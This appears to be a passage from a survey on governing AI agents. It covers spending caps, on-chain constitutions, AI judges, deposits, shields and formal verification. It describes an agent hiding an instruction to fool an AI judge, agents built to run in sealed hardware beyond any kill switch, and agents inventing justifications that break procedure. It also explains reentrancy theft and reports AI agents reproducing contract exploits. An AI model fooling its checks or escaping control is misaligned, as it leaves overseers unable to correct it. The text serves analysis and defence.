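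There is little public evidence of how much money agents have lost. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate by ERC-8183's designers that agents on one platform, Virtuals, had exchanged over 3 million dollars without escrow or verification. The estimate is unaudited and measures the money exposed to loss rather than the money lost. Without figures for losses, it is hard to tell how often a cap has contained a compromised agent.

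### If someone can forge the signature

An account's policy is only as secure as the signatures the account accepts. Ethereum accounts normally use signatures based on the elliptic curve secp256k1, as Bitcoin does. An attacker who forged the agent's signature would still be bound by the policy and could take at most 10 USDC per interval from the streaming customer. Forging the owner's signature would let the attacker remove the policy and take everything in the account.

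This possibility became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear from the statement whether Ethereum's signatures are affected. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

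In a later report, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, Abrams (2026) writes that the foundation warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash. The foundation said that ordinary wallets and the blockchain itself were safe. Stone (2026), in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*, relays a New York Times report that the companies' discovery involves elliptic curves. The foundation has called one curve, BN254, insecure. As of 8 December, no laboratory or government agency had said that secp256k1 was affected.

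Smart-contract accounts have an advantage here because they can change their signature method. According to a reply in the *ERC-4337* discussion, the standard doesn't verify signatures and leaves their meaning "entirely up to the account". An account could therefore require a post-quantum signature if its owner installed code to verify one. AESP's signing software already offers ML-DSA-44, a signature method from NIST's post-quantum standards. An owner should change the main key first, because an attacker who broke it could remove the account's policy even if the session key were post-quantum.

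## On-chain constitutions with lawmaking, judges and penalties

A spending policy suits an agent with one owner. When agents belonging to many people and companies work together, no owner can write rules for all of them or see what the others' agents are doing. Several researchers have therefore proposed putting a system of government for agents on a blockchain, with procedures for making rules, judging breaches and punishing them.

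The highest rules in such a system are its constitution. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) defines a constitution as a set of rules that binds every agent, whoever built it, and governs how agents and people make and change the lower rules. Under this definition, a constitution is also harder to amend than the lower rules and is enforced by something separate from the agents.

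### How AgentCity makes a rule

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) presents the most detailed of these designs. It divides power so that agents make the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge. Ruan and Zhang argue that anyone can read a contract on a public blockchain, unlike an agent's reasoning, which nobody can inspect reliably.

In AgentCity, humans write the constitution and the rules of procedure, and agents cannot change either. The agents write only the lowest level of contracts. These "laws" are closer to project plans than to a criminal code, because they divide a job into tasks with budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds.

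Suppose some funders want a public guide to a city's clinics. A law for this project would go through these steps:

1. An agent proposes dividing the work into collecting opening hours (with a budget of 300 dollars), translating them and checking them. The proposal needs five sponsors.
2. A clerk agent publishes data on past performance. The other agents take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds.
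3. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and at least 60% of agents must take part. The proposal that wins the most head-to-head comparisons is approved.
4. An automatic check compares it with the constitution, for instance to make sure that the budget is within bounds.
5. Another clerk agent, the Codifier, enters the approved terms into a contract template.
6. A program compares the contract with the proposal, term by term, and rejects any mismatch.

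Agents then bid for the tasks, and the system scores each bid:

score = 0.6 × reputation × skill match + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget)

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and newcomers start at 0.5. If an agent with a reputation of 0.9 and exactly the right skills bids 240 dollars for the 300-dollar task, it scores 0.62. An equally skilled newcomer who bids 150 dollars scores only 0.50, and would have to bid less than 60 dollars to win. Humans set the weights, so neither established agents nor newcomers can vote to change them in their own favor.

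Before anyone evaluates the work, the winning agent must submit a hash of its work log, so it can't rewrite the log afterwards. Software then looks for unusual behaviour, verifies the result and updates the agent's reputation. For valuable tasks, several agents repeat the work and the system compares their results.

### Owners and judges

Every agent in AgentCity has a human owner, and any agent it creates has the same owner. Penalties fall on that person, who can lose a deposit. Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that if owners control their own agents, the whole society of agents will behave well. This assumes that most owners act in good faith. The approach also works poorly for harms that benefit the owners. If all of them profit when their agents keep prices high, none has a reason to intervene.

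In the paper's outline of the registration code, the contract checks only that the owner's address isn't zero. A clerk agent, the Registrar, must verify that a real person is behind the address. The design relies on the clerks being honest, although a corrupt one could do great damage. For example, the Codifier might write a contract with a hidden condition that sends the money elsewhere. Automatic checks would catch crude tampering, but Ruan and Zhang estimate that a human reviewer would spot a hidden condition only 30–50% of the time. They call the remaining risk unacceptably high for critical infrastructure.

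A panel of human judges can freeze agents, order penalties and amend the constitution. To discourage bribery, each judge also puts up a deposit. With q judges and a deposit of s each, Ruan and Zhang calculate that

cost of bribing the panel ≥ ⌈2q/3⌉ × s

where the brackets mean rounding up. They set s at the value of the project divided by q. With the recommended seven judges and a project worth 70,000 dollars, each judge deposits 10,000 and a briber has to pay five of them at least 50,000.

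Ruan and Zhang's conclusion that bribery would be irrational holds only if the briber stands to gain less than 50,000 dollars. Someone who could steal the whole 70,000 would come out 20,000 ahead. The calculation also assumes that corrupt judges risk losing their deposits. Taking a judge's deposit requires five of the seven votes, so if five judges are corrupt, the two honest ones can't punish them. The bound therefore depends on a separate watchdog that Ruan and Zhang add to the design.

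### An experiment without results

Ruan and Zhang have designed a large experiment and published their predictions in advance. In each run, 200 language-model agents share a limited pool of resources and have 200 rounds to complete ten milestones of 25 tasks each. The designers give 60% of the agents a cooperative personality, 25% a self-interested one and 15% an adversarial one. They compare four conditions, with ten runs of each:

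| Condition | Rules | Judges and financial incentives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | None | None |
| Emergent | Norms in the agents' prompts | None |
| Structural | Contracts that the agents make | None |
| Full | Contracts that the agents make | Both |

Halfway through, the experimenters add 15 adversarial agents, remove 20 agents with high reputations and declare one completed milestone a failure. A second experiment compares only the baseline and the full system, using 50 to 1,000 agents. Ruan and Zhang predict that agents will complete more than 80% of the milestones under the full system and fewer than 40% without rules.

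The paper reports that the AgentCity experiments are in progress, with no results yet, and that a pilot with five agents and mock contracts showed the set-up to be feasible. So there is currently no evidence that AgentCity governs agents better than a prompt does.

Even good results would leave important questions open. The experiment simulates the human owners and replaces the judges with fixed decision rules, so it can't test how fatigue or bribery would affect judges. The full system adds judges and financial incentives together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Five of the added agents vote as a bloc to test whether the system detects collusion, but they submit identical rankings, which is the easiest pattern to detect.

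The experiment also can't test one of the main reasons for letting agents make rules. Ruan and Zhang cite research by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people follow rules they made themselves more than identical rules others impose on them. Testing whether this is true of agents would require a condition in which humans impose the same contracts.

### Secure hardware, registries and compliance tokens

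Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, describes a related system with the same three branches. The agents work inside secure hardware, and disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", a court whose members decide through smart contracts. The judging branch verifies results before the system releases them or takes any irreversible action, which is safer than imposing a penalty later.

Participants put up deposits in the project's own token, NETX, so the size of the penalties depends on the token's price. If the price falls by 80%, a $10,000 deposit drops to $2,000. Ruan illustrates the system with a settlement of securities trades across several countries, but this is a worked example, not a trial. Ruan acknowledges that the theory does not yet explain why everyone should accept a DAO's decisions.

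*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS, a framework that resembles a regulator more than a parliament. It would enter AI agents in a global registry and sort them into four levels of risk. For example, it would ban agents for mass surveillance, require strict audits and insurance for agents that diagnose patients, and let the makers of simple personal assistants certify their own products.

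An agent that meets the standards receives a compliance token, which its owner can't transfer. If the agent later breaks the rules, a smart contract can revoke the token. Crowdsourced jurors settle disputes. A DAO updates the standards and gives extra votes to experts and to members with good reputations. This gives a lot of power to whoever decides who counts as an expert.

Much like membership under ERC-7777, the token restrains an agent only if hospitals, websites and other agents refuse to deal with agents that lack one. Chaffer and colleagues have not tested ETHOS. They warn that some of its parts may be incompatible, and they suggest trying it first in a single industry such as finance.

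### The oracle problem

All these systems have to find out what agents have done. Chaffer and colleagues give the example of an agent that distributes disaster relief. It sends most of the supplies to large cities, where delivery is cheap, and neglects remote communities. A blockchain could record every decision the agent made, but a contract cannot detect that people in a village went hungry.

The same is true of a hospital agent that reports checking 50 prescriptions and finding that no patient came to harm. The contract cannot distinguish an honest report from a false one with the same signature, time and number. It has to rely on an oracle for information about the report's honesty and the patients' condition. This dependence is known as the oracle problem.

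ETHOS would use several oracles and have validators vote on whether the oracles' data are accurate. Extra oracles add little if they all copy the same hospital log. Validators who approve false data would lose a deposit, but the system first needs a way to determine which data are false. If it punishes whoever disagrees with the majority, a validator who knows the majority is wrong may keep quiet.

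### AI judges

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that a network of specialised agents might reach general intelligence before any single model does, and that safety work should therefore cover the markets in which agents trade. They propose using AI models as oracles for contracts that set the payment for a task and its constraints, such as data the agent must not access. An AI judge reads the finished work and the constraints and returns "pass" or "fail". The contract then releases the payment, or withholds it and alerts an overseer.

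This would let contracts cover qualities that ordinary programs can't measure. The funders of the clinic guide could require it to be "accurate and easy to read", and a language model could judge thousands of such texts a day.

Whoever controls the judge largely controls the rules. If the judge tends to fail long texts, agents will write short ones to get paid, even though the contract doesn't mention length. If the company that runs the judge replaces the model, the standard can suddenly change without any change to the contract. A contract should at least specify the model version and the exact instructions it receives.

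The judge can also be wrong about the facts. A guide with invented opening hours may look accurate to a model that can't call the clinics. The agent that wrote the guide also has a reason to influence the verdict, for example by hiding an instruction in the text that tells the judge to pass it. Tomašev and colleagues say in a footnote that judges need protection from manipulation, should come from independent bodies, and should undergo strict performance tests. These requirements deserve more than a footnote, because the contract carries out the verdict even when it is wrong.

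An appeal would help. The contract could hold the payment for a week and let either side ask a person to review the verdict. Ghoroghi similarly says somebody must audit automatic checks in buildings, publish their margin of error and offer a remedy when they are wrong. Ghoroghi still thinks a fallible check is worth having, just as an imperfect court is different from no court. That seems right for small payments, where people can correct most mistakes later.

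### When a deposit deters

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents put down a deposit before they take on high-stakes tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that an agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. With p as the chance that the overseer catches a breach, D as the deposit and G as the gain from the breach, the deposit deters a breach only if

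p × D > G

Ruan and Zhang use the same condition, with an extra factor for the share of the deposit that the offender loses. Suppose an agent could gain 500 dollars by inventing the clinics' opening hours:

| Chance of detection | Deposit | Expected loss | Does it deter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $1,000 | $200 | No |
| 60% | $1,000 | $600 | Yes |
| 20% | $3,000 | $600 | Yes |

The condition also covers an agent that keeps cheating until someone catches it. If each attempt has a 20% chance of detection, the agent cheats five times on average and gains 2,500 dollars, so the deposit has to be larger than that.

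Very large deposits can drive out honest agents when judges make mistakes. If the overseer wrongly takes the 3,000-dollar deposit in 1% of honest jobs, honest agents lose an average of 30 dollars a job. Those that earn 20 dollars a job would leave, while dishonest agents, which earn more, might stay.

Irreversible harm is harder to address with penalties. Suppose a hospital's agent can save 50 dollars by skipping an allergy check. Its owner has deposited 10,000 dollars, and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected loss is 1,000 dollars, 20 times the gain, so the deposit easily meets the condition for deterrence. But the agent might still skip the check by mistake, and if the patient dies, no payment can undo the death. The hospital needs a governor that blocks the prescription until the check is complete.

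A deposit is also useless if the harm is discovered after the owner has withdrawn the money. Ghoroghi points out that penalties work only on agents that value what the institution can take from them. Ghoroghi would instead put a simulation of the building between the agents and its equipment, and refuse any command predicted to break a rule. This would block the command regardless of what the agent values, although the prediction can be wrong.

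### Who can change the rules

Mistakes in a constitution are permanent if nobody can change it. AgentCity already has a mistake that would need fixing, because under the default settings its treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700. If it started with $1 million and nobody could change the fees or payments, it would run out of money in about 21 months.

An owner who can change the rules can fix such a mistake within minutes, but can also raise the fees and keep the money. Giving this power to token holders spreads it more widely only if they vote. If a project has a million tokens and the holders of only 8% of them vote, someone with 40,001 tokens, about 4% of the total, can decide the outcome alone.

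AgentCity gives each agent one vote regardless of wealth, but one person can own many agents. Registering an agent requires a deposit, which the owner gets back when the agent leaves in good standing, so extra votes cost little more than the temporary use of the money. These votes decide only how to divide up work, which limits the damage an owner of many agents can do. Amendments to the constitution go to the panel of human judges, so the people who interpret the highest rules can also rewrite them. This is odd for a system based on the separation of powers, and it makes the soundness of the constitution depend on the panel.

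Ghoroghi proposes a test for which rules should be hard to change. A rule belongs in the constitution if the worst harm that current rule-makers could do to others by changing it is greater than the worst harm from being stuck with it. In a block of flats, a minimum winter temperature passes this test because the current owners might lower it to save money, and future tenants, who have no vote, could fall ill. The price of electricity fails because a price that is hard to adjust would soon be badly wrong. Somebody still has to estimate these harms, but the test directs attention to people who are absent when others make the rules.

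### Agents that may be hard to stop

AgentCity's penalties rely on every agent having an owner who can correct it, but some developers deliberately build agents that nobody can control after launch. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who work on such agents and analysed ten recorded talks.

These agents typically run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't inspect or alter. The agent keeps its signing keys there and pays for its computing in cryptocurrency. According to the interviews, the main attraction is trust, because people can't steal the investors' money if they don't have the keys.

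The same seal also prevents anyone from correcting the agent. Hu and colleagues conclude that such agents have no kill switch by default, and that it is unclear who would be liable for the harm they do. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) lists the parties who might be liable as model providers, hardware makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can see inside the sealed environment. A court could fine the person who launched the agent, but the agent would keep running.

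Sources disagree about how unstoppable these agents are. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens and create successors, as a case where no human can intervene to stop them. But a developer told Hu and colleagues that Spore.fun has a kill switch, and that the server stops running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. The switch doesn't respond to harm, so an agent running a profitable fraud would survive.

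Most of these agents also depend on ordinary companies. One interviewee said that most would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or their access to outside services. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the operators of an agent's servers can shut it down even if it has a wallet.

This dependence may not last. An agent that uses an openly available model doesn't need an account with an AI company, and one that rents computers from a decentralised network doesn't rely on a single host. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) reports that developers can already deploy agents on such a network through a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and the blockchain Oasis. In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), Qu, Zhao and colleagues think agents could soon pay for and extend their own operation without human help.

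Hu and colleagues note that adding a kill switch brings back the human control that these designs are supposed to remove. One interviewee suggested a compromise that lets a group freeze an agent jointly. For example, any three of five trustees might be able to stop the agent but not move its money. This would protect investors from theft by the trustees, but not from a permanent freeze.

The developer has to build in this power before launch. Andy Ayrey, the artist who created the chatbot Truth Terminal, considered something similar after the chatbot had attracted a large following and millions of dollars' worth of tokens. Ayrey planned a charitable trust whose board would hold the chatbot's assets and guide it. That plan depended on a creator who wanted oversight, and a less responsible one could launch an agent without any. AgentCity could refuse to register that agent but couldn't stop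 it from operating elsewhere.

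## What formal verification proves about governors and contracts

If nobody can correct an agent or a contract after launch, its rules have to work from the start. Testing covers only the situations somebody tries. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program, or a simplified model of it, has a stated property in every case. For governors, the usual method is model checking, in which software checks every possible run and either confirms the property or finds a run that breaks it.

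### A robot on a grid

Winfield's team had tested their consequence engine on small wheeled robots, but a few dozen runs cannot rule out a rare failure. In 2015 Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine to check it with AJPF, a model checker that explores every path a Java program can take. AJPF needs a world with a finite number of states, so they used a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. A robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

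AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because that is false. In some runs, the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to fall in, and the robot would fall in before reaching them.

The team therefore proved something narrower. Write r for the robot, h₁ for human 1, B for "believes" and □ for "at every moment from now on":

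□( B(r, danger(h₁)) ∧ B(r, path(h₁)) → □ ¬B(r, fallen(h₁)) )

Whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that human 1 has fallen in.

This formula refers only to the robot's beliefs, so a robot would satisfy it even if its camera missed the fall or it never noticed the danger. On the grid, the beliefs are accurate because the simulation supplies them, but the accuracy of a real robot's perception would need separate evidence.

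The same formula holds for human 2. But when the team exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, they found that human 1 never falls into the hole and human 2 falls in with probability 0.71875 (23/32). The two results are consistent because the formula guarantees a rescue only when the robot has a path, and whenever both humans moved towards the hole together, the hole was between the robot and human 2. A reader who saw only the proof could easily think that human 2 was safe.

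The layout of the grid caused this. The robot can't detect danger until the humans have moved, and by then it has already gone to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. If it had chosen at random among equally good squares, it might sometimes have had a path to both humans at once. It would then have had to abandon one, and the formula would have failed.

Because these results depend so much on the grid, Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine by itself. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. In every case, the engine selected an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if all four actions were predicted to do so. This proof doesn't depend on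 where the hole is, but it still doesn't show that the predictions are correct.

### The least bad plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved a similar property for an agent that chooses between whole plans. Their earlier conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, explains the method with an agent that flies an uncrewed aircraft. The agent normally follows the rules of the air. When no approved plan works, it gets others from a planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. The concerns are ranked by severity. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is least severe, and it breaks ties by comparing the other violations.

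In one scenario another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers these plans:

| Plan | Concerns it might violate | Ranks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn left | The turn-right rule | 2 |
| Return to base | Avoiding other aircraft | 4 |
| Make an emergency landing | The minimum height, avoiding objects on the ground, avoiding other aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

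The agent turns left. If that fails too, it returns to base, and it lands only as a last resort.

The team let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that the model checker covered every order in which the agent might try these plans. They proved that the agent picks a plan that violates an ethical concern only if every other untried plan violates one that the agent ranks as at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states, so the problem was very small.

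The ranking itself could be wrong, and a model checker could still prove that the agent had chosen the least bad plan by that ranking. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and the agent can either turn off the runway or continue towards a crewed aircraft. The paper's text ranks damage to the agent's own aircraft at 1 and a collision with the crewed aircraft at 4, but the program listing swaps these numbers. The listing is probably wrong, since the agent reportedly turned left off the runway. An agent that applied the stated rule to the listing's numbers would continue towards the crewed aircraft.

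The planner's labels could also be wrong. Dennis and colleagues wrote them by hand for each scenario, so the result in the 2016 paper holds only relative to the agent's beliefs.

### A house that would not evacuate

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) divide the properties worth proving into two kinds. Some show that a program applies its ethical theory correctly, as the proof about ranked plans does. Others show that the program has the right rules, by checking what it does in cases where people agree on the answer. For example, the team checked an aircraft making an emergency landing against every combination of four possible sites. It would land on an empty public road only if no empty field was available.

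Their best example of the difference is a smart home that has to respond to a fire at night. Its program follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that allows an action to have bad side effects but forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity.

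If the house turns on the lights, people can see to get to safety, and the benefit is ten times the cost. But the principle forbids this because having the lights on counts as a bad effect and is also the means by which people escape. The house therefore doesn't evacuate anyone. The problem doesn't arise in daylight, when nobody needs the lights, so a daytime test would have missed it.

The program applied the doctrine correctly, but the designers had described the electricity wrongly. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved that description without noticing the consequence. The developers couldn't agree on a solution at first, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of having the lights on, which takes it out of the chain of causes that leads to the escape.

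### Shields

The consequence engine evaluates one action at a time, so it can choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones for the next step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that solves this problem. A designer supplies a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. From these, an algorithm derives a shield, which blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable. A shield does much the same job as GRACE's Guard, except that it looks ahead.

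Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Suppose that each second the car can speed up by 1 metre per second, hold its speed, or brake by 1 metre per second, and that it then moves at its new speed for a second. Write (d, v) for a car that is d metres from the edge and moving at v metres per second. The rule is □(d > 0), meaning that the car never reaches the edge. The algorithm works backwards from the violations:

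- Any state in which d is 0 or less is lost.
- From (1, 3), even braking carries the car over the edge, because it still moves 2 metres. So (1, 3) is lost.
- From (4, 4), braking leads to (1, 3), and the other choices take the car to the edge or beyond it. So (4, 4) is lost.

The algorithm continues until it finds no more lost states. The shield then blocks any action that leads to one. At (8, 3), the shield blocks speeding up because it would lead to the lost state (4, 4), although the car would still be 4 metres from the edge. The shield allows braking, and it also allows holding speed, which leads to (5, 3), where the car can still stop 2 metres short.

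The algorithm treats anything uncertain in the environment as a move by an opponent. If the road might be icy, so that a moving car could slide an extra metre each second, the algorithm assumes it always will. Holding speed at (8, 3) then leads to (4, 3), from which the car can't stop in time, so the shield allows only braking at (8, 3). The proof for a shield derived for a dry road is valid only on a dry road, and on ice that shield would let the car hold its speed and go over the cliff.

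A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. It can also do this during training, so an agent that learns by trial and error doesn't have to take an unsafe action to learn to avoid it.

### When some risk is unavoidable

Sometimes no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that calculates each action's risk, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds it, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

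The tool was tested in a simulated world with slippery tiles beside lava. Agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% soon learned to reach the goal and rarely fell in. The agent without a shield also learned the task reasonably well, but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk, because small risks add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total under a limit without interfering with some agents that would have stayed under it anyway.

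The proof uses an example in which a coin toss sends a robot into room A or room B. Each room has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit on crashes is 50%. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one of the rooms crashes half the time, which is within the limit. A robot that takes the shortcut whichever room it enters always crashes. When a robot in room A heads for the shortcut, the shield has no information about what that robot would have done in room B. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it permits the robot that always crashes. If it blocks either one, it interferes with a robot that was within the limit.

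A shield that blocks every avoidable risk doesn't have this problem but can be very strict. In Heck and colleagues' larger model of drone deliveries, such a shield allowed only 16% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety. They designed a shield that gradually learns which of the agent's risky choices fit within the limit. With a limit of 20%, it allowed 73% of the choices and kept the risk at 19.7%. In another of their tests, where the limit was 1%, an agent with a simpler shield that judged each action separately failed 48% of the time.

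The drone model had about 87,000 states, and the new shield could check about 900 choices a second. That is fast enough for many robots, but the model is still tiny. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a robot's surroundings give 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and every further fact doubles the number. Pranger and Könighofer's tool has to list each state separately, which restricts it to small problems. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) proposes one way to handle larger problems: split the model into parts, compute a shield for each, and allow only the actions that all the relevant shields permit.

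Designers also rarely know the exact probabilities in the real environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that estimates a range for each probability from samples and plans for the worst case within those ranges. The resulting guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

### A shield for booking travel

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts shielding to language-model agents that follow a company's written procedures. In its example, an employee asks for a business trip. The company's manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking and bans flights under 500 kilometres. It allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left.

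These are all prohibitions or conditions, and an agent that did nothing would break none of them. MENTOR therefore adds a duty in temporal logic, where F means "eventually":

F(train booked ∨ flight booked)

The shield stops the agent from declaring the task finished while this duty is outstanding, and suggests a call that would make progress. This partly solves the problem that obligations pose for governors that only filter proposals.

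Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR in eight domains. With the shield, small open models followed the procedures better than larger commercial models did without it. But the guarantee is weaker than the one for the car, because a second language model has to turn requests and tool results into facts for the shield. Agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason to book business class. If the second model accepted such a reason as real, the shield would allow the booking.

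### A spending cap as an invariant

Smart contracts are better suited to proof than robots are, since their code is usually short and every node runs it in the same way. For the company that caps its agent's spending at 100 dollars a day, the natural property to prove is an invariant, meaning a statement that is true before and after every transaction:

□(spentToday ≤ 100)

The proof starts with a new contract, where spentToday is 0, so the invariant is true. The prover then shows that no function can make the invariant false if it was true beforehand. The payment function checks that spentToday + amount ≤ 100 before it adds the amount. The function that starts a new day sets the total back to 0, and deposits don't change it. So the invariant holds after any sequence of transactions. A similar proof could cover the 10 USDC cap on the streaming subscription.

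Such a proof would not protect the money from someone who stole the owner's key. If the owner can change the cap, the most anyone can prove is spentToday ≤ cap, and a thief with the key can raise the cap to a million before making a payment.

Upgrades cause a related problem because a proof applies only to the verified version of a contract. Many contracts pass each call to a second contract that contains the rules, and an administrator can replace that second contract to fix bugs.

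A contract that holds ether but has a cap of 100 dollars needs an exchange rate from an oracle. The code can ensure that amount × price ≤ 100, but only for the price it receives. If ether is worth 3,000 dollars and the oracle reports 3 dollars, the contract can pay out 33 ether, worth 99,000 dollars, without breaking the invariant.

The invariant may also be the wrong one. "spentToday" is a number that the contract stores. If a second function sends money without adding to this number, it can empty the account while the invariant stays true. A better invariant would be that all transfers out of the account since midnight total at most 100 dollars. But even that would let the agent spend 100 dollars just before midnight and another 100 just after, or grant someone an allowance to spend tomorrow.

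### The DAO

The DAO, the investment fund that lost about $50 million worth of ether in 2016, performed two steps in the wrong order. When an investor withdrew money, the contract sent the ether before setting the investor's recorded balance to zero. On Ethereum, sending ether to a contract can run that contract's code, which can call the sender again before the first call has finished.

Suppose a fund with this flaw holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker and 90 to other people. The theft works like this:

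1. The attacker's contract asks to withdraw. Its recorded balance is 10, so the fund sends 10 ether.
2. The payment triggers the attacker's code, which asks to withdraw again. The recorded balance is still 10, so the fund sends another 10.
3. After five payments, the attacker's code stops asking, and the fund finally sets the balance to zero.

The attacker now has 50 ether. The fund has 50 left but owes the other investors 90.

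The fund should satisfy the invariant that it always holds at least as much ether as the sum of its recorded balances. The faulty code would have passed verification under a model in which each withdrawal finishes before the next begins, because a single withdrawal takes 10 from both the fund and the records. Finding the bug requires a model that includes calls that interrupt other calls. Setting the balance to zero before sending the ether fixes it.

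### AI agents that find the bugs

Attackers still find expensive mistakes in contracts. According to Anthropic, an attacker stole over $120 million in November 2025 by exploiting the rounding direction in Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of how well AI agents could find such flaws. The benchmark consisted of 405 contracts that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and the agents attacked them only in simulation. The most informative results come from 34 contracts that people exploited after March 2025, which the models could not have learned about in training. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together reproduced 19 of these attacks, with simulated thefts of $4.6 million, as CyberInsider reports in *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits, discover two zero-days*. The researchers call this a lower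 bound on the economic harm such abilities could cause, in a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*.

All 34 contracts had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, so the 56% success rate doesn't apply to contracts in general. Agents also examined 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*, GPT-5's simulated revenue from this search was $3,694, against costs of about $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract.

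A profit of 218 dollars is small, but the figures probably understate what an attacker could do today, because these models are now a year old and newer ones are much more capable. At about a dollar per contract, it also makes sense to attack contracts that hold too little money to interest a human expert.

Developers should run the same search before they launch a contract, but they need to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. They can repair a flaw found after launch only if the contract allows upgrades, and then whoever holds the administrator's key can also remove the spending cap.

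### Stating the right property

A proof can rule out whole classes of flaws, including ones nobody has found. Since 2025, AI has made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. A model can write the proof, and a small program then checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. As proofs get easier, more of the difficulty lies in stating the right property.

The formula about the robot on the grid is a good example of how easily this can go wrong. In the 2015 paper, the first bracket closes before the arrow:

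□( B(r, danger(h₁)) ∧ B(r, path(h₁)) ) → □ ¬B(r, fallen(h₁))

Read literally, this formula covers only runs in which the robot believes, from the start and at every later moment, that human 1 is in danger. No such runs exist, because the robot can't detect danger until the humans have moved. The formula is therefore true even if the robot ignores everyone. The explanation beside it makes clear that Dennis and colleagues meant the stronger version, but a proof checker would accept either.

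Engineers can catch some of these mistakes by using the model checker to search for a run in which the "if" part of the formula is true. If no such run exists, the formula holds only because its condition never occurs, so the proof is no evidence that the rule works. They can also break the program on purpose, for example by deleting the line that enforces the spending cap. If the proof still succeeds, the property doesn't describe the cap correctly.

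AI can also help write the properties. MENTOR turns a company's manual into logic by using one language model to translate the rules and another to write examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour. A program checks the translation against the examples, and the models revise their work where the two conflict. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the translation captures every requirement. If both models misread a rule in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the mistake, so someone who knows the company's procedures should still read the examples.

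A proof made before launch also can't cover everything that happens to an agent that keeps learning, or to a system that strangers' agents can join. For these cases, Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, recommends that agents also check their own behaviour while they run. Someone still has to specify what to check for, which earlier work cited by Costantini describes as the biggest bottleneck in runtime checking.

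## Why written rules fail in open environments

A proof about a governor covers only the situations in its model, and an agent may meet others. An environment is open if nobody can list in advance everything in it that might matter. Chess is closed, a fenced-off warehouse is nearly closed, and a hospital ward is open, as is the web. The argument against relying on written rules in open environments has three premises:

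- An open environment produces situations that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
- In those situations, a fixed set of rules either gives a verdict anyway or gives none.
- Some of the results will be badly wrong.

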